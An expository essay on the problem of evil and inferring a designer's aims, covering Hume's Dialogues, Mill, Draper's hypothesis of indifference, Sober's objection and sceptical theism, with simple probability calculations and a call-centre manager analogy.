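In Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, Philo compares the world to a house in which every room is uncomfortable and the windows, fires and stairs cause noise, darkness and draughts. The architect may prove that moving any one door would make things worse. We would still blame the architect, because someone with skill and good intentions would have drawn a better plan for the whole house. A flaw that is extremely hard to repair once the rest of the design is in place might have taken no extra effort to avoid at the beginning. Natural selection cannot restart a design from scratch,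 so a flawed eye that no small change would improve is much less surprising as its product than as an architect's.

Philo traces most suffering to four features of the world. First, pain moves animals to act, though a reduction in pleasure might have been enough. Second, the world runs on general laws. Third, creatures have barely enough strength and ability to survive. Fourth, the parts of nature work inaccurately, so that rainfall, for example, varies enough to cause droughts and floods. He allows that all four may be unavoidable for reasons we don't know, but says none seems unavoidable to us.

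He has an answer for those who, like Leibniz, thought God would have to disrupt the order of nature to prevent evil. Much of nature already looks irregular to us, so a maker could intervene without anyone noticing. Ships on useful errands might always meet a fair wind. A few small changes to the infant Caligula's brain might have made him a good Roman emperor instead of a cruel one. If these repairs really are easy, they are the kind that separated sincere managers from indifferent ones.

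Philo ends with four hypotheses about whatever caused the universe: that it is perfectly good, that it is perfectly malicious, that good and malicious causes oppose each other, or that it is neither good nor malicious. He thinks a mixture of good and ill can't prove either of the first two, and that the steadiness of nature's laws counts against opposing causes. He therefore considers it by far the most probable that the cause is neither good nor malicious, and cares no more about good and ill than about heat and cold.

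Philo's list leaves out the sort of designer we have met most often, who cares somewhat about those affected but cares more about other things, or can't do everything. Cleanthes, another speaker in the dialogue, had suggested a good maker with limited power. Philo answers him mainly by saying that the world isn't what we would expect from such a maker, but what we would expect depends on how limited the maker's power is.

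### Mill on what contrivance implies

In his essay "Theism", published in 1874 after his death, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that signs of design in nature are evidence against an all-powerful designer. To design something is to arrange means to an end, and someone who could get the result just by willing it wouldn't need means. People don't use machinery to move their arms unless they are paralysed. So the more ingenious we find the eye, the more difficulties its maker must have had to overcome.

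Leibniz would have replied that even an all-powerful God has to choose, because some goods exclude others. Mill thought such a being could make the goods compatible. That is impossible if having both would be a contradiction, as with a world that always follows simple laws and yet has exceptions to them. Mill's inference also fails if the maker values the means for their own sake, as Malebranche's God valued simple means, but it is reasonable if the maker wants only the result.

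Because Mill had limited the maker's power, he could ask what the maker wanted without first explaining away every misfortune. He thought most of the apparent design in plants and animals only keeps them alive for a while, which is no evidence for or against the maker's kindness. A smaller part concerns pleasure and pain. Pleasure usually comes from the normal working of the body and mind, while pain usually seems to result from an accident, such as a collision with something outside. Mill saw no sign that anyone had designed anything to cause pain. He cautiously concluded that the maker wants creatures to be happy but has other aims that matter more.

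Philo's remarks about pain are an obstacle to this. An animal needs organs to feel pain, and he thought producing that feeling took as particular a contrivance as producing sight or hearing. If somebody designed those organs so that animals would avoid injury, the designer intended the pain as a means, much as Bratman's Terror Bomber intends the children's deaths. Mill could answer that the designer didn't want pain for its own sake, and the usefulness of much pain supports this answer. So the evidence against malice is fairly good, but an indifferent maker who only wanted animals to survive would also have given them pleasure and pain.

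Mill thought a supposed creator might also lack foresight, since a workman can know his materials well enough to build an admirable machine and still have little idea what other forces will interfere with it. Such a creator could therefore lack both the unlimited power and the complete foresight that Bayle and Leibniz took for granted, and the case would be much more like a human manager's.

### Draper's hypothesis of indifference

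In 1989, the American philosopher Paul Draper turned Philo's comparison into an explicit argument about probabilities. He compared theism, the belief in an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good creator, with a "hypothesis of indifference". On that hypothesis, neither the nature nor the condition of sentient creatures on earth results from the kindness or malice of anyone but humans. The hypothesis would be true whether an indifferent maker produced us or nobody did.

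Draper asked which hypothesis would lead us to expect the pain and pleasure we observe. Much of this pain and pleasure helps animals survive and reproduce. Hunger makes them look for food, and burns make them avoid fire. If nobody arranged these feelings for the animals' benefit, we would expect them to serve survival and reproduction as teeth and lungs do. We would also expect some useless suffering as a by-product, such as the pain of an animal trapped in a fire. A good creator, however, would care about pain and pleasure in themselves, and would need a moral reason to let pain occur. Draper saw no reason to expect that these moral reasons would happen to distribute pain and pleasure to suit survival and reproduction. He concluded that the pattern is much more probable on the hypothesis of indifference.

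This is better than counting the world's evils because it uses the way pain is distributed. It is like looking at which customer calls go unsolved rather than how many. If staff drop exactly the calls that lower their pay, we can explain this well without mentioning the manager's concern for customers.

Howard-Snyder (1994), in *Theism, The Hypothesis of Indifference, and the Biological Role of Pain*, examines each of Draper's arguments and concludes that they fail. Alvin Plantinga instead argued that a believer could accept that indifference better explains the distribution of pain and pleasure, and still rationally believe in God on the strength of religious experience. Silver (2002) argues that this defence fails.

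Plantinga's believer is in much the same position as Philo's traveller who arrives already convinced that the maker is good. Whether this position is reasonable depends on whether religious experience is evidence of a good maker. If it is, the believer knows the maker through something like personal acquaintance as well as through the work.

### Sober on unknown goals and abilities

Elliott Sober, an American philosopher of biology, thinks we often can't make such comparisons. To say how probable a feature is if somebody designed it, we need to know what the designer wanted and was able to do. We know this about watchmakers because we are familiar with them, but we don't know it about a supposed designer of the eye. That designer may have wanted animals to see, may not have cared whether they could, or may have wanted them to see and failed.

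The same objection defeats a popular argument against a creator. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that no sensible creator would have chosen the panda's clumsy "thumb", an enlarged wrist bone that it uses to strip bamboo. Sober replies that Gould's argument also assumes we know what a creator would choose.

Suppose a designer who could make anything and wanted the best possible tool for stripping bamboo had a 0.1% chance of producing the panda's thumb, while a designer who enjoyed adapting old parts to new uses had a 50% chance. If the two designers are equally likely, the thumb has about a 25% chance of appearing. If the first is 99% likely and the second 1%, the chance is only about 0.6%. Without evidence about designers, we have no basis for choosing any particular figure between 0.1% and 50%.

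Sober insists on evidence about the designer's goals that doesn't come from the feature in dispute. Without that requirement, a defender of design could suppose that the designer wanted exactly the thumb that pandas have. The thumb would then be certain to appear, but one could suppose the same about any feature, so this provides no support for design. For natural selection, we do have independent evidence. Breeding, fossils and genetics show that it modifies parts that ancestors already had, which makes a thumb built from a wrist bone unsurprising.

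Sober's objection is strongest when nobody will say anything about the designer. Draper's opponents say that theirs is perfectly good and can do anything, which ought to rule out some worlds. A world containing only agony, for example, would be hard to reconcile with such a designer. It is still uncertain how much suffering the designer might have reasons to permit.

### Reasons we might not see

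In 1979 the American philosopher William Rowe described a fawn that is caught in a forest fire and dies after several days of agony. Nobody can think of any good that required this. Rowe inferred that probably no good did, and that an all-powerful and good God would have prevented the suffering.

Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that we may treat a failure to see something as evidence that it isn't there only if we would probably have seen it if it were. Plantinga later gave the example of looking into a tent. If you see no St Bernard, there probably isn't one, but there may be plenty of midges you can't see. Wykstra thought God's reasons would be more like the midges, since we understand God's purposes about as well as a month-old baby understands its parents'. This position is now called *sceptical theism*. Michael Bergmann, who also defends it, argued in 2001 that we have no good reason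 to think the goods we know about are representative of all the goods there are.

Wykstra's condition follows from the likelihood ratio. Suppose that, if a good reason exists, we have a probability *s* of seeing it. We then fail to see it with probability 1 − *s* if it exists, and we certainly fail if it doesn't. The failure is therefore

1/(1 − *s*)

times as likely if there is no reason. If *s* is 0.9, the ratio is 10, and someone who gave the existence of a reason a 50% chance should lower that to about 9%. If *s* is 0.05, the ratio is only about 1.05 and the chance falls only to 49%.

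The condition makes just as much sense for human designers. A customer who can't think why the call-centre manager kept his pay scheme has learned little, because customers don't see his budget. If an auditor has read the budget and questioned the staff and still can't think of a reason, she has learned much more.

Many separate failures to see a reason can add up, however. Suppose we examine 100 evils and see a reason for none of them. If each reason had an independent 5% chance of being visible, we would miss all 100 only about 0.6% of the time, so missing them all would be strong evidence that at least some of the evils have no such reason. The sceptical theist has to say that the chances aren't independent, because one limitation of our minds hides all the reasons. That is plausible if the reasons concern goods we can't conceive of, but less so if they concern familiar ones such as courage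 and compassion.

Rowe took the comparison with parents further. Loving parents who can't explain a painful treatment to a small child still stay at the bedside and show the child that they care. If God is like a parent, we might expect more people to feel comforted while they suffer. The sceptical theist can answer that God may also have hidden reasons for staying silent.

That answer worsens another problem. If we can't tell what reasons God might have for permitting a fawn's agony, we presumably can't tell what reasons God might have for deceiving us. Erik Wielenberg argued in 2010 that sceptical theists therefore have no good grounds for trusting what they take to be God's promises. Sceptical theists can reply that we trust people without considering every reason they might have to lie. But we trust people largely because we know how people behave, and sceptical theists say we can't judge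 God's conduct that way.

If a designer's reasons are completely beyond our understanding, we can't accuse the designer of not caring, but the designer's aims become harder to find out, because we can't give much weight to the designer's own assurances either. It would be odd for the call-centre manager to tell customers that they couldn't possibly understand his reasons and then expect them to believe his mission statement.

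### One flaw and many makers

Earlier in the *Dialogues*, Hume has Philo list makers who could have produced a world like ours. It might be the first attempt of an infant deity who later abandoned it in shame, the work of an inferior deity whose superiors laugh at it, or the product of a deity's old age. Several deities may have built it together, as people build a ship. Even a fine ship may come from a stupid carpenter who copied a design that others had improved over many generations. Likewise, many worlds may have been "botched and bungled" before this one.

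These makers differ in power, knowledge and values, and a lack of any one can produce the same flaw. The upper limit we used for the call-centre manager, which is *c*/(*qp*) for a single harm, shows how the three trade off. In the table, *c* is how much the maker would have to give up to prevent the harm, in units of whatever else the maker values. The maker assigns probability *p* to the harm and probability *q* to the repair working.

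| Maker | *c* | *p* | *q* | Most the maker could value preventing the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, but knew everything relevant | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Powerful, but thought the harm unlikely | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Powerful, but knew of no reliable repair | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Powerful and well informed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Able to prevent it without giving up anything | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

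All the makers leave the same harm in place, though the first three may care a hundred times as much as the fourth. The last maker, the one Bayle had in mind, can't have given any positive weight to preventing it. Leibniz denied that *c* was zero. We could try to measure *c* for a manager and ask what he expected, but for an unknown maker all three columns of numbers are guesses. Bad planning makes the maker's aims even harder to infer, since Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate a designer's mistakes from the designer's goals.

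Comparing different parts of the work can narrow the range of possible explanations a little. An octopus has no blind spot because the nerves in its retina lie behind the light-sensitive cells. If one maker designed both the octopus's eye and ours, that maker was able to build an eye without a blind spot. Hume's rule allows this inference because the skill appears in the work. Inability is then a poor explanation for our blind spot. The maker may have given it little weight, which would be reasonable, as most people never notice theirs. Or the maker may have designed our eyes first and learned from the mistake.
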